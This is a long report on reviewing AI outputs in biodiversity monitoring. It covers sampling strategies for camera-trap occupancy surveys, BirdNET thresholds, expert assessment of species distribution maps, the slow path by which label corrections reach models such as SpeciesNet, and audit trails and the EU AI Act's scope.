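Many monitoring programs can review only part of what a classifier produces. A common approach is to accept outputs above a confidence threshold and have people review the rest, on the assumption that most errors have low scores.

Low-scoring outputs are usually more likely to be wrong, but if most outputs pass the threshold, those that pass can still contain more errors in total than those that fail. At Gorongosa, nearly four in five of the model's answers passed, and about 11% of those were wrong. The low-confidence pictures would contain as many errors only if the model got about 42% of them wrong. Even then, reviewing every low-confidence picture would have left half the errors in the data.

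### Five ways to choose images

Tabak (2026) compared several ways of choosing what to review, using four camera-trap surveys from the United States, South Africa and Malawi. People had already labeled all the images, so Tabak could simulate partial reviews, estimate occupancy from each, and compare the results with those of a full review. The simulations selected capture events, meaning groups of images taken together, in five ways:

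- at random;
- from those with animals;
- spread across the cameras;
- least certain first, as in active learning;
- by confirming the classifier's suggestions that an occupancy model would count.

Confirming suggestions gave occupancy estimates closest to those from the full review. Reviewing the least certain events first did little better than choosing at random. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average difference from the full review's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

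| Basis of the estimate | Images reviewed | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet alone, where it knew the local animals | None | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| SpeciesNet alone, Malawi | None | 0.24 |
| Random review | 25% | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Two-step procedure, described below | 15% to 27% | 0.04 or less |

Where SpeciesNet could recognize the animals, reviewing a random quarter of the images gave worse estimates than reviewing none, because the random review counted an animal as detected only if someone had reviewed its picture. Suppose a camera has a 40% chance of recording a resident animal in any one week, always in a single capture event. If people review a random quarter of the events, the weekly chance of a confirmed detection falls to 10%, and the chance of none in five weeks rises from about 8% to 59%. An occupancy model can allow for missed detections, but with so few confirmed detections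 left, it has little information for estimating how many were missed.

### Why the least certain images add so little

An occupancy model counts all the pictures of a species at one site in one week as a single detection, so reviewers need to confirm only one picture for each combination of species, site and week, which Tabak calls a species-site-week.

Suppose a camera records 60 clear deer events, one clear bobcat event and 15 blurry, low-scoring events in a week. Confirming the best picture of each species takes two reviews and provides both detections required for the model. A reviewer who starts with the least certain events must first go through the 15 blurry ones, many of which may show more deer or nothing identifiable. A random quarter of the events would include about 15 deer events and would miss the bobcat three times out of four.

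Active learning would select the blurry events because they might still be useful for training a classifier. But they do little to improve the occupancy estimate unless one of them contains the only picture of a species at that site in that week.

### The two-step procedure and when to stop

In the procedure Tabak recommends, people first review two capture events from every camera. They then work in rounds, checking the classifier's most confident suggestion for each combination of species, site and week that nobody has confirmed yet. After each round, software retrains a model of the project's own species on the new labels, and the next round uses that model's suggestions.

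The project stops when a round confirms fewer than one new species-site-week for every five capture events reviewed. A round of 400 events that confirmed only 70 would be the last. In the simulations, reviewers confirmed 0.6 to 1.0 new species-site-weeks per event until they had confirmed 92% to 98% of them, and then the yield fell below 0.2. Tabak suggests allowing about 1.5 capture events for each species-site-week that the first step shows, so a project with 2,000 should expect to review about 3,000 events.

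People who only confirmed SpeciesNet's suggestions could not have added the Canada lynx and nyala that it missed. The project's own model can learn such a species from the first step's labels, and the procedure's error of 0.04 or less includes the lynx. But the first step samples few events, so it can miss a rare species. If a species appears in 1% of the events at each of ten cameras and nowhere else, two random events per camera have only an 18% chance of including it. A project that is interested in a particular rare animal should search for it separately.

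The simulated reviewers also took their answers from the existing labels. Real reviewers would see a confident suggestion first, and some would accept it when it was wrong. With only one picture per species-site-week, a wrongly accepted suggestion puts a false detection directly into the occupancy model. Projects that adopt the procedure therefore have good reason to test their reviewers with planted errors.

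The procedure also suits occupancy better than studies of daily activity, for which one confirmed picture a week would be far too few.

### Choosing reviews by what they add to the estimate

Tabak's final estimates leave out every image that nobody reviewed. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, describe a method that keeps the unreviewed images and treats their scores as weak evidence. Software then ranks the possible reviews by how much each would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the quantities the ecologist wants to know:

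expected gain = H(φ) − E[H(φ | answer)]

Here φ stands for both the probability that each site is occupied and the effects of conditions such as elevation or time of day. H measures the uncertainty about φ, and E averages over the expert's two possible answers, "present" and "absent", weighted by their probabilities. If an expert has already confirmed a lynx at a site, checking another doubtful lynx picture from there would add almost no information about whether lynx use the site. Checking an equally doubtful picture from a site without a confirmed lynx could change the estimate considerably. A rule based only on the classifier's score would rank the two pictures equally.

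The researchers tested this rule against four others, including random choice, highest score first and most uncertain first, on camera-trap images of 25 species and sound recordings of 50 birds. Their method's estimates generally approached those from fully labeled data after fewer reviews than the other rules needed. This supports Tabak's conclusion with different data and a different statistical model.

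But they chose the most common species in each dataset, because very rare ones are hard to model even with complete labels. The results are therefore weak evidence about rare species, which may be the ones managers most need help with. The software also starts by showing the expert the highest-scoring items until the expert confirms one detection, because it needs an example of how real detections score. Tabak's procedure is easier to explain and run, which may matter more to a small program than avoiding some additional reviews.

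### Why one score means different things

For sound recordings, the choice of what to review usually comes down to a threshold. As in the lynx example, how far to trust a given score depends partly on how common the species is at the site:

odds that the clip contains the bird = odds before seeing the score × (frequency of that score among clips with the bird ÷ its frequency among clips without it)

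Suppose a score is ten times as frequent among clips with the bird as among clips without it. At a site where the bird calls in 30% of clips, a clip with that score contains the bird about 81% of the time. At a site where it calls in 1% of clips, a clip with the same score contains it about 9% of the time. A threshold that works well at the first site would fill the second site's records with false positives. The tenfold ratio can also change between sites, because background noise and similar-sounding species make some places harder for the classifier.

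*A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues, January 2026) compared BirdNET's detections with local experts' labels for recordings from 67 sites. The table shows average results at a threshold of 0.1. For the species lists, precision is the share of the species BirdNET reported at a site that it identified correctly at least once.

| Region | Precision, calls | Recall, calls | Precision, species list | Recall, species list |
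|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 57% | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| Asia | 68% | 26% | 27% | 53% |
| Central and South America | 71% | 46% | 34% | 59% |
| Europe | 61% | 51% | 28% | 69% |
| North America | 65% | 52% | 37% | 70% |
| Oceania | 69% | 45% | 62% | 61% |

In Africa, BirdNET missed about three-quarters of the calls, partly because the software did not include 16% of the species the experts heard there. Reviewing its reported detections could not recover the missed calls. The species lists at this low threshold were also mostly wrong everywhere except Oceania, where the recordings came only from Hawaiʻi and New Caledonia.

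A higher threshold would remove many of the false species, but it would also remove some correct detections, and how many depends on the species. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.75, they kept most of the correct detections of the chestnut-capped brushfinch and removed nearly all the false ones, but they lost at least 90% of the correct detections of the great reed warbler. Results for a species in one place may not apply in another. Earlier studies cited by Funosas and colleagues put BirdNET's precision for the common raven at 29%, 66% and 94%.

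Setting a separate threshold for each species worked well in northeastern Vermont, where Thompson and colleagues obtained a bird community similar to the one people recorded in field counts. Species-specific thresholds did less well in *Aggregated time series features boost species specific* (Singer, 2024). When based only on BirdNET's scores, they reached 90% precision for 31% of 61 species, while conservative thresholds shared by all species did so for 48%. Thresholds that also used the pattern of detections over time did so for 70%. The score alone evidently leaves out useful evidence, such as whether a detection is isolated or one of many that morning.

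### Errors that gather at one site

*Detecting and reducing heterogeneity of error in acoustic classification* (Metcalf and colleagues, 2022) showed that a classifier can be accurate overall but perform poorly at particular sites. Suppose a classifier reports a bird 10,000 times across ten sites. Nine of the sites account for 9,500 reports, 94% of which are correct. The tenth accounts for the other 500, of which only 20% are correct. Overall precision is still about 90%, which looks good enough to publish.

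A random check of 100 reports would include only about five from the tenth site. The reviewer would probably find some errors among them but could easily take these for part of the expected 10%. Checking ten reports from each site takes the same effort and would find about eight errors at the tenth site, too many to overlook easily. Because the sites contribute unequal numbers of reports, the analyst would have to weight the results to calculate overall precision.

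### The marsupial outside its range

In May 2026, a camera trap in the Morrocoy reserves in northern Colombia photographed a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*. A general-purpose AI model identified it as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon that is not known to live in Colombia. People had given the model the photo's location and a description of the animal's posture, face and tail. A specialist at EAFIT University confirmed that the animal was *M. myosuros*, according to *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026).

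The wrong name would look plausible to someone who doesn't know Colombian mammals, but software could flag it by comparing each suggested name with a list of species known from the country. In another case from the same fieldwork, a porcupine that taxonomists recognized as a separate species only in 2025 received an older name. Checking suggestions against a current list of accepted names would help there. Both checks can work even when the AI reports high confidence in its answer.

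*Is conservation AI ready?* also tested GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, on 10,000 photographs of Colombian vertebrates from iNaturalist. The model named the right species for 9.5% of them. The rate was about 17% to 19% for mammals and reptiles and below 5% for amphibians, birds and fishes. The test required a species name for every photograph, so the model could not decline to answer or name only a broader group. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a careful project would perform, but it does show the risk of asking a general-purpose model for a species name and recording whatever it returns.

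Range checks can cause errors if software uses them to discard identifications. BirdNET reports only species that birdwatchers' records suggest are likely at that place and time of year. Funosas and colleagues found that the rufous-faced warbler was present in 969 recordings but was on BirdNET's list of possible species for only 111 of them, and BirdNET never reported it. A survey could miss a returning predator or an invasive species in the same way. Sending out-of-range identifications to a specialist is safer than discarding them, because each one is either a mistake or something the agency would want to know about.

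### Matching the review to its purpose

Which outputs people should review depends on the purpose of the review. To improve the model, they should label varied and informative examples, including many uncertain ones. To improve an estimate, they should review the outputs it depends on. For example, an occupancy survey needs a confirmed picture for each species, site and week, while a corrected total needs a random sample that includes outputs where the model reported nothing. If a decision depends on one record, a qualified person should check that record, however high the model scored it.

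Reviewing only the most confident suggestions will usually make a classifier look more accurate than it is, so a program that wants to publish an accuracy figure also needs to review a random sample.

Most programs have more than one purpose and can divide their review work among them. A lynx survey could use Tabak's procedure for its occupancy estimates and reserve some expert time for records that would change a decision on their own, such as the first lynx in a valley where someone has applied to build. Such records should be rare enough for experts to check every one.

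## Can an expert judge a predicted species range?

A predicted species range is harder for an expert to check than a photograph of an animal, because much of the map covers places where nobody has looked for the species. Reviewers can only compare the map with what they know about the species and the region. If they disagree with the model about those places, nobody can tell which is right until somebody surveys them.

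### How a range model is fitted and scored

Software fits a species distribution model by comparing conditions such as rainfall and elevation at sites where the species has been recorded with those at many "background" points, where people may never have searched. It uses the differences to score every cell on the map. A threshold then turns the scores into a range with an edge.

The number of sightings in a place depends on how common the species is there and on how much people look. In the notation of van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *OCELOT*, a paper on a deep-learning range model from Google DeepMind:

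λ = α × e

Here λ is the rate of sightings, α is how common the species is and e is the observers' effort. If either α or e is zero, there are no sightings, so nobody can tell from the records alone whether a place is unsuitable habitat or has never been visited.

Analysts usually test a model on records they did not use to fit it. The AUC, also used in the bird-sound studies, is here the chance that the model scores a random record higher than a random background point. The true skill statistic (TSS) requires a score threshold that defines the predicted range. It is the share of records inside that range plus the share of background points outside it, minus 1. A map that includes 90% of the records and excludes 80% of the background points has a TSS of 0.7.

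Both scores depend on where the background points are. Suppose a model ranks sites with a mountain frog above 70% of background points in the same mountains, on average, which is an AUC of 0.70. If the analyst adds nine times as many background points from hot lowlands, and the model scores all of them below every frog site, the AUC rises to 0.97, even though the model's predictions for the mountains are no better.

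### Ranges predicted from paintings

Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, showed that a model can score well even when its environmental data are false. They modeled the distributions of 509 European species using real climate and topography data, and again using false data derived from paintings. Most of the painting models had AUC and TSS values that ecologists would classify as good, and some scored better than the models with real data.

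The likely reason is that neighboring parts of a painting have similar colors, and records of a species cluster. If a species lives in the Alps and the painting happens to be dark blue there, the model learns to associate dark blue with the species. Test records picked at random come mostly from the same mountains, so the model scores well on them.

The scores were better at separating real models from meaningless ones when the test records came from different areas than the training records. The choice of test also mattered in *OCELOT*. When van Merriënboer and colleagues withheld whole blocks of the map, up to 600 km in size, satellite data improved the results by 51%. Earlier researchers had concluded that environmental data added almost nothing to a model that used only the coordinates of each place, but they had tested close to existing records.

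Even those blocks contain records only from places people chose to visit. For plants, Arens and colleagues tested their models on 53,336 vegetation plots where botanists had listed every species, so a plant missing from the list counts as absent. This is a much better test, but the typical plot covers 100 square meters and each model cell covers a square kilometer, so a plant missing from the plot may grow elsewhere in the cell.

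### BioModelos: experts help build the map, then rate it

BioModelos, run by Colombia's Humboldt Institute, asks experts to judge whether a map makes biological sense. Velásquez-Tibatá, Olaya-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *BioModelos*, describe the process:

1. A core team gathers records and runs automated checks. Experts then examine the remaining records on a map, correct names or coordinates, and flag records they cannot fix.
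2. Experts draw a rough outline of the area the species could have reached and list the types of land cover where it can survive.
3. The core team fits the model. Species with ten or more records get a standard method called MaxEnt, while those with one or two get a 10-kilometer buffer around each record.
4. Experts use a slider to choose what share of the known records the range may leave out, from 0% to 30%. They can also outline areas where the model predicts too much or too little, and the core team edits the map.
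5. Experts score the map from 1 (no credibility) to 5 (complete credibility). An average of 3 or more makes it "validated". If no map of the species passes, the experts can change their inputs or ask for a new model.

The pass mark is low enough that a map passes if one expert rates it 5 and another, who finds it worthless, rates it 1. The experts who rate a map belong to the group that helped build it, and everyone who contributes to or validates a model becomes one of its authors. Naming them helps accountability, but their ratings are not an independent check.

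By October 2018, BioModelos had 475 experts and planned to model 980 species. The experts had validated 78 maps, another 172 were waiting for validation, and 502 were under development. Experts had validated maps for 37 of 38 primates and all 20 zamias (a group of cycads), but only four of 277 species in the main bird group. The most successful expert groups needed the maps for their own risk assessments or conservation plans. Velásquez-Tibatá and colleagues do not report how many maps the experts rejected.

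*Inteligencia Artificial para la conservación y uso sostenible de la biodiversidad* reports that some of the service's later maps had errors at the range edges, and that the public site offers maps that have passed both expert review and a 70% reliability threshold.

### NatureServe: reviewers comment and modelers decide

NatureServe, a US non-profit, models habitat for at-risk species with a network of state programs that keep records of those species. Its reviewers see a map of low, medium and high habitat probability, a summary of the methods, and any comments on earlier versions. They see the underlying records only if they have permission.

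Reviewers can move the three thresholds, draw areas to add or remove, and comment on the environmental variables that influenced the model most. They then give the map one to five stars and explain their rating. NatureServe's guide to the review tool describes what usually happens after a review.

| Stars | Reviewer's opinion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This kind of model is unlikely to work for the species | Modelers map the species another way |
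| 2 | Large parts of the map are wrong | Modelers revise it before recommending any formal use |
| 3 | The general pattern is right, with some concerns | Modelers probably revise it before it informs decisions |
| 4 | Good approximation | Modelers recommend it or refine it further |
| 5 | Very good representation | Modelers most likely recommend it |

The modeling team weighs the reviewers' comments rather than relying on an average score. Reviewers are also asked how confident they are and which part of the range they know. These details matter because three stars can also mean that the reviewer thinks the map is decent but doesn't know enough to be sure. Readers therefore can't tell from the rating alone whether a map has known faults or whether nobody was qualified to judge it.

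A project for the US Defense Department gives some figures on the results. Tarjan (2024), in *Creating an Installation-wide Library of Improved Distribution Maps*, reports that NatureServe built 53 models in three years and published 50. Experts judged the other three unfit for use and beyond repair:

- The records of the desert massasauga, a rattlesnake, were unclear about which form of the snake people had seen.
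- The whooping crane ranges widely, and its model had only moderate scores.
- People manage the Sonoran pronghorn so intensively that its range was a poor subject for a habitat model.

Of the first seven models, NatureServe revised five after expert review (those for a turtle, a toad and three lizards) and withheld one, so the reviewers clearly did more than approve what they were shown. But we can't tell from these counts whether the revised maps were more accurate. Tarjan expects the detailed maps to confine endangered-species rules to a smaller area and free land for military training, so a population that a map wrongly leaves out could lose protection.

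Reviewers can also affect the score used to evaluate the model. Arizona Game and Fish Department's *Charadrius montanus Habitat Suitability Model (HSM) assessment metrics and metadata* (2021), a summary of a model for the mountain plover, reports a true skill statistic (TSS) of 0.96. Expert reviewers had picked the best algorithms and set the threshold behind that figure, so the score is not independent evidence that their choices were right.

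### Two botanists and 1,188 plants

If experts can recognize a good model, they should mostly agree with each other. In *Assessment of a large number of empirical plant species niche models*, Smart, Jarvis and colleagues (2019) asked two experienced botanists to rate models of 1,188 British plants, including mosses and their relatives. For each species, the botanists saw seven curves showing how its predicted occurrence changed with conditions such as rainfall, soil acidity and vegetation height.

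They rated 39% of the curves "poor", 30% "moderate", 25% "good" and 6% "excellent". Nearly all the models had an AUC above 0.8, and most were above 0.9, but the ratings were unrelated to AUC.

Both botanists rated the same 45 randomly chosen species, without knowing which species they had in common. They gave the same rating to 43% of the curves. If they had used each of the four ratings just as often but assigned them at random, they would have agreed on about 32%. One expert's approval is therefore weak evidence that a model is good.

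Part of the problem was how the curves were displayed. Each curve averaged four modeling methods and held all other conditions at their median values, which can produce combinations of conditions that the plant never encounters. For the frog orchid, a plant of short grassland on lime-rich soil, the average hid that some methods had found the expected pattern and others had missed it completely. The experts were also judging habitat preferences, not a range on a map, and a botanist might do better with a map of familiar countryside.

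### Reviewing maps for 100,000 species

Deep-learning models make the shortage of reviewers much worse. *OCELOT* covers 100,000 species and trains on about two billion sightings. BioModelos had one expert for every two species on its list. At that ratio, *OCELOT* would need nearly 50,000 experts. Asked about a project covering almost 2,500 species, NatureServe staff said in *Advances in Habitat Suitability Modeling and Range-mapping to Support Conservation Decisions* (2020) that they had about 90 reviewers, all unpaid. NatureServe's OneRange project, which it presents as a collaboration between people and AI, made refined maps for four endangered species.

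Developers therefore test these models mostly against existing data. For *OCELOT*, these data include range maps from eBird and the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Arens and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark for using coarse expert range maps as the standard. If such a map leaves out a valley where the species lives, a model that correctly includes the valley loses points.

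Experts could also misread what *OCELOT* predicts, which is the share of all sightings in a place that would belong to a given species. A bird that lives throughout a species-rich tropical forest might account for only 0.5% of sightings there. A reviewer who took that low number to mean the bird was probably absent would wrongly correct the prediction.

Nobody can review every map, so it makes sense to start with species for which the model is likely to be weak. Average scores are a poor guide to which species those are, as Arens and colleagues show. In their study, deep-learning models did better than single-species models for rarely recorded plants, but only after the researchers corrected for uneven sampling. The deep-learning models had no consistent advantage for well-sampled plants.

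### What experts know, and what they may have missed too

The best argument for expert review is that experts know things that aren't in the data. A model may predict suitable forest on both sides of a wide river that the animal has never crossed. It may also include a valley where hunters killed the last of the animals 30 years ago. NatureServe gives reviewers a standard phrase, "unlikely to be occupied", for places with the right conditions that the species probably hasn't reached.

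Local people can know a species well. *Reconciling expert judgement and habitat suitability* (Aizpurua, 2015) cites interviews in which shepherds gave reliable information on where spur-thighed tortoises lived and how common they were. It also warns that an expert's knowledge may not extend beyond their own region.

The main argument against relying on experts is that they may have learned the range from the same records as the model, or made those records themselves. If biologists have always surveyed near roads, a species will appear to live near roads both in the database and in their experience. *The influence of scale-dependent geodiversity on species distribution models* used BioModelos expert maps that came from the same records as the study's models. Agreement between an expert map and a model's map could therefore reflect their shared data.

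Studies differ on whether expert maps show larger or smaller ranges than other evidence does. For 330 North American butterflies, *Matching expert range maps with species distribution model predictions* found that almost all disagreements between expert maps and models came from expert maps including places the models rated unsuitable. For birds, *Batch-produced, GIS-informed range maps for birds based on provenanced, crowd-sourced data* found that habitat maps built from eBird records were on average 12% larger than published ranges. The habitat map was larger than the published range for 55% of vulnerable species and 31% of species at lower risk.

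The bird results are more worrying for conservation, since a project could damage a population that the published map leaves out. But neither comparison is enough to judge how good the experts are, because the butterfly study uses a model as the standard, and some of the extra area on the bird maps is predicted habitat where nobody has confirmed the bird's presence.

In a more direct test, ten commercial fishermen in the Gulf of Finland marked where they thought pikeperch spawned, within waters they felt able to judge. Researchers compared the maps with 156 samples from a survey of newly hatched fish. All ten fishermen had decades of experience, but only five of their maps showed a positive relationship with the survey results, so experience alone was evidently a poor way to choose whom to trust. Together, the maps improved the model's predictions when it had few survey samples, but made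 practically no difference when it had all of them.

### A field test that could separate knowledge from habit

Esri's *GIS for Science, Volume 3 Preview* lists field validation as the step after expert review in NatureServe's process, and describes crews who used model results to find several new populations. Searching the most promising places is a good way to find rare plants, but it cannot test an expert's decision to remove an area from the map unless someone also searches that area.

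In a fair test, experts would first mark the parts of a predicted range they would keep and the parts they would remove. Surveyors would then visit random sites in both, without knowing which were which. The sites should have similar model scores and include many places far from roads with no earlier records. The surveyors would visit each site several times to account for animals they missed on the first visit.

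Suppose surveyors find the species at 40 of 100 remote sites that the experts kept in the predicted range. If they find it at only five of 100 remote sites that the experts removed, the experts had information that the model lacked. If they find it at 38, the experts probably removed those sites because nobody had looked there. If kept and removed sites differ only near roads, that would suggest that the experts' knowledge is real but limited to places they know.

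The survey should also cover sites that both the model and the experts left out, because their shared mistakes would be there. It should record the habitat as well as the species. Including a valley where hunting wiped out the animal would be an error on a map of where the species lives now, but the same valley could be a good site for reintroducing it.

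## What happens to a correction, and who must act on it

When a reviewer changes a photograph's label from "fox" to "wildcat", the model that made the mistake stays the same. It will probably mislabel the next similar photograph too, unless somebody uses the correction to change more than that record. Different people control the possible changes, and some changes take much longer than others.

| What changes | Who controls it | Typical delay | Documented case |
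|---|---|---|---|
| The record | The project's reviewers | None | A new species name on Wildlife Insights |
| The threshold | The data analyst | Hours or days | A separate BirdNET threshold for each species in Vermont |
| The list of species expected in a region | The developer | Until the next software update | The country filter on Wildlife Insights |
| The training set | The developer, or a local project that retrains the model | Months | New versions of the Wildlife Insights model |
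| The map | The mapping agency | Until the next release | Disputed clearings in Brazil's PRODES survey |

Correcting a single record can help protect an at-risk species. Wildlife Insights hides the exact locations of these species by limiting public coordinates to a tenth of a degree, about 11 kilometers, but this protection depends on the species name. If the model labels a rare antelope as a common one and nobody notices, the platform could publish the exact location of the photograph. The platform's terms of use make the person who uploads the pictures responsible for confirming or correcting the software's identifications of sensitive data before publication.

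An analyst can apply a new threshold to a whole survey the same day. This removes doubtful detections, but it doesn't train the classifier to distinguish calls it has confused.

Filtering predictions by a country's species list can remove errors before anyone reviews them. Wildlife Insights (2020) reported that its country filter removed at least 15% of the model's errors on average. According to the model's documentation, Google's *SpeciesNet*, the software replaces an excluded species with a broader group, such as its family. If lynx returned to a country whose list excluded them, a reviewer could correct the first photograph, but the software would keep giving later photographs a broader label until the developer changed the list. The output file keeps the classifier's five best guesses from before the filter, so an analyst could search those for lynx.

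### How a correction reaches the Wildlife Insights model

In June 2021, Le Hoang Phuc asked the Wildlife Insights team how many days it would take for a user's corrections to improve the model (*Question about AI model update*, 2021). The team replied that it retrained the model manually. It would announce a planned retraining, ask for projects in which users had identified every image, choose the suitable ones, and then train and test a new version. The process could take several months, and the team couldn't say when the next retraining would start.

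Users waited seven or eight months between model releases in those years. The December 2020 model was trained on 11.6 million images and covered 732 species. Wildlife Insights' *August 2021 New Features Report and AI update* (2021) announced a version with over 12 million images and 886 species. Wildlife Insights' *New AI model released* (2022) announced the April 2022 version, with 15 million images and 993 species, and Wildlife Insights' *Latest AI model released with 35 million images trained* (2022) announced the November version, with 1,295 species. The August 2021 model appeared less than six weeks after the team's last reply to Phuc, when the team had probably already chosen its training data, so corrections that Phuc's organization made that summer may have had no effect on the model until April 2022 at the earliest.

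The team said it wanted to retrain more often and automate more of the work, so the delay may now be shorter. But many corrections never reach the model. Birch and Morris report that Wildlife Insights holds about 200 million images with human-verified labels. SpeciesNet's training set contains just over 65 million images, some of them from other collections, so at least about two-thirds of the verified images were not in it. Some may be near-duplicates that would add little to training, and others may have arrived after training.

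Users also cannot require the platform to use their corrections. The terms give the platform a permanent license to develop conservation models with uploaded images and labels, even after a user closes the account, but do not oblige it to retrain any model.

### Can a local project retrain SpeciesNet?

SpeciesNet is open source, so a local project can retrain it without waiting for Google. Google has no official procedure for this but offers a tutorial. As of June 2026, the company knew of eight local versions, including one for 212 categories of animals in the Australian state of Victoria and another for small animals in Ohio. Addax Data Science made five of the eight, which suggests that many projects still need a specialist.

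The Wildlife Observatory of Australia (WildObs) made two more models. It also shares its new images and training data through Wildlife Insights, where they can help other projects. This is probably the best arrangement available, because local users get a better model quickly and the developer may eventually use the same labels to improve the global one.

### Corrections that stay on one computer

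Projects that run SpeciesNet on their own computers usually correct its predictions in another program. The developer does not see those corrections unless somebody sends the labels and pictures. Cowans (2026) describes wildtag.ai, a free desktop program that supports expert review and exports the results in a standard format. Because it runs offline, projects can use it without an internet connection and keep control of sensitive data, but corrections stay on the computer until the project exports and shares them.

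Sharing the images can also be slow. In *ShadowWolf*, Dede and Förster (2025) collected about 91,000 images, totalling 139 gigabytes, in two German wildlife parks. A million images of that size would take up about 1.5 terabytes, a very large upload for a remote field station.

An online platform avoids the separate transfer, but corrections can still go unused. Under the process described in 2021, Wildlife Insights considered a project for training only if users had identified every image. A project that used Tabak's two-step procedure would therefore not qualify, even if its occupancy estimate was good. Its staff could complete the project by accepting all the remaining suggestions, but this would add the model's unchecked answers to the labels offered for training. It would be better for Wildlife Insights to accept partly reviewed projects and use only the images that someone had examined.

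### Retraining that makes old answers worse

Retraining changes the internal numbers, or weights, that a model uses to recognize all its species. If most of the new examples show wallabies, changes that help the model recognize wallabies can make it worse at recognizing deer. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting". Developers usually guard against it by mixing old examples with the new ones and testing the new version on both.

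A model's overall accuracy can rise after retraining even if it gets much worse at identifying one species. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 test images, including 20 errors on the 100 images of a rare cat. After retraining, it makes 700 errors in total, but 60 on the cat. Its accuracy has risen from 90% to 93% overall but fallen from 80% to 40% for the cat.

In 2020, Wildlife Insights set aside 350,000 images to compare successive versions of its model, and it publishes results for individual species. This is a sensible safeguard, but the test set covered only species with more than 100 images and records from at least five cameras, so it could not detect a decline in accuracy for the rarest species.

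Dede and Förster are developing a camera system that detects wolves near livestock fences and drives them away. Their software labels new images, members of the public vote on what the images show, and the team uses the combined labels to train a new version. The team then tests the old and new versions on 1,140 images that people labeled by hand, 952 of which show wolves. If the new version does not perform better, the team collects more data and tries again.

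That prevents the team from adopting a version that does worse on the test images. But all the images come from wolf enclosures in the same two parks, so a higher score would not show that the model had improved on mountain farms. A project should also test a retrained model on places and species that the new training data did not cover.

Some local versions are designed to recognize far fewer species. Addax Data Science's model for Hawaii covers only 13 groups of animals. It may work better for those 13, but it has no label for a newly arrived invasive species outside them. Running the global model as well would give reviewers a chance to notice such a species.

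Switching to a more accurate model can also create a false trend. Suppose a species lives at 30% of sites every year, but the old model's false positives raise the estimate to 36%. After the switch, the estimate falls to 30% and the species appears to have lost a sixth of its sites. A program can correct this by running the old pictures through the new model, if it has kept the originals. According to Birch and Morris, SpeciesNet can process at least 250,000 images a day on a computer with a basic gaming graphics card, so an archive of 1.8 million would take about a week.

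### When the model's own mistakes return as training data

Reviewers who accept a wrong suggestion turn the model's mistake into a human-verified label. Suppose the model mislabels 100 of 1,000 pictures. If reviewers correct 70 of those and leave the correct labels unchanged, 30 wrong labels remain, now marked as human-verified. Each one repeats an error the model already makes, so training on them can make those errors harder to remove.

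The same labels also make a poor test, as on iNaturalist. The original model would agree with 930 of the 1,000 labels and appear 93% accurate, although its real accuracy is 90%. Automation bias would widen that gap because reviewers would accept more of the wrong suggestions.

A "human-verified" label doesn't show how carefully the person looked. Wildlife Insights estimates that an expert can process 300 to 1,000 images an hour, and the students in the Queensland field course worked much faster than that. Most of their labels may well be right, but a developer who wants examples of two similar wallaby species should prefer labels from people who identified the animals without seeing the model's answer.

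Some services also allow training on answers that nobody has checked. Antenna's *Terms of Use* (2025) let Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, train its models on users' images and on the annotations those models produce. Training on a model's confident answers can work, as the Gorongosa study showed, but the people running the project need to know which labels came from the model.

Over time, programs may have fewer people who can make good corrections. In allAfrica's *AI in Nature Conservation* (2026), five researchers from a group that assessed emerging conservation issues in South Africa warn that automatic identification could contribute to a decline in taxonomic knowledge. They describe that decline as more severe in low-income African countries with many species. Their warning is a forecast rather than a measured effect of AI, but a program that stops training people to identify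 animals will eventually struggle to find reviewers for difficult cases.

### What an audit trail must hold

An audit trail is a record of how a piece of data came to have its present value. Many camera-trap projects exchange data in the Camtrap DP format, which wildtag.ai uses for its exports. The format's fields show who or what made the current identification but leave out much of its history. SpeciesNet's output file contains some of the missing information.

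| What an auditor needs to know | Camtrap DP field | SpeciesNet output field |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person or a machine make the identification? | `classificationMethod` | All entries come from the machine |
| Which person or model made it? | `classifiedBy` | `model_version` |
| When? | `classificationTimestamp` | None |
| How certain was it? | `classificationProbability` | `prediction_score` |
| What other species did the model consider? | None | `classifications` |
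| Which part of the software produced the final label? | None | `prediction_source` |
| Did the reviewer see the model's answer first? | None | None |

The Camtrap DP fields describe the most recent classification. If a model labels a picture "bobcat" and a reviewer changes it to "lynx", the method changes from "machine" to "human" and the reviewer's name replaces the model's. The method and name change in the same way if the reviewer accepts "bobcat". Someone reading the file later can't tell a correction from an acceptance, so they can't use the file to calculate how often reviewers disagreed with the model.

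A project can fix this by saving the original output and adding a new entry for every later decision. Each entry should contain the old label, the new one, the reviewer, the time and the reason for any change. The project should also record the threshold, the country setting and whether the reviewer saw the model's suggestion before answering.

This history is most useful when somebody discovers a fault. If one version of a model confuses domestic goats with mountain goats, the project can find every "mountain goat" label that came from that version and check those pictures again. Without the version number, it would have to check every picture labeled "mountain goat" or leave the errors in place. The project should also keep a list of the reports and decisions that used the affected records, because correcting a database does not change a permit that an agency has already issued.

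### Does EU law require human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its *Annex III* lists eight areas of high-risk use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, but environmental monitoring is not one of them. A classifier that identifies animals in photographs or maps forest loss is therefore not high-risk merely because an environment agency uses it.

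Some environmental uses come closer to the list:

- A safety component in the management of a water supply is high-risk. This could include a model that detects contamination and shuts an intake.
- A system that public authorities use to judge eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services" is high-risk. The Act's preamble gives examples such as health care, social security and housing assistance, so satellite checks on farm subsidies probably fall outside this category.
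- A system that assesses an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk. A check for deforestation concerns whether a borrower meets an environmental condition, so it probably does not count unless the bank also uses it to judge the risk of default.
- A system that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal case is high-risk. A satellite map that supplies evidence of illegal logging does a different job.

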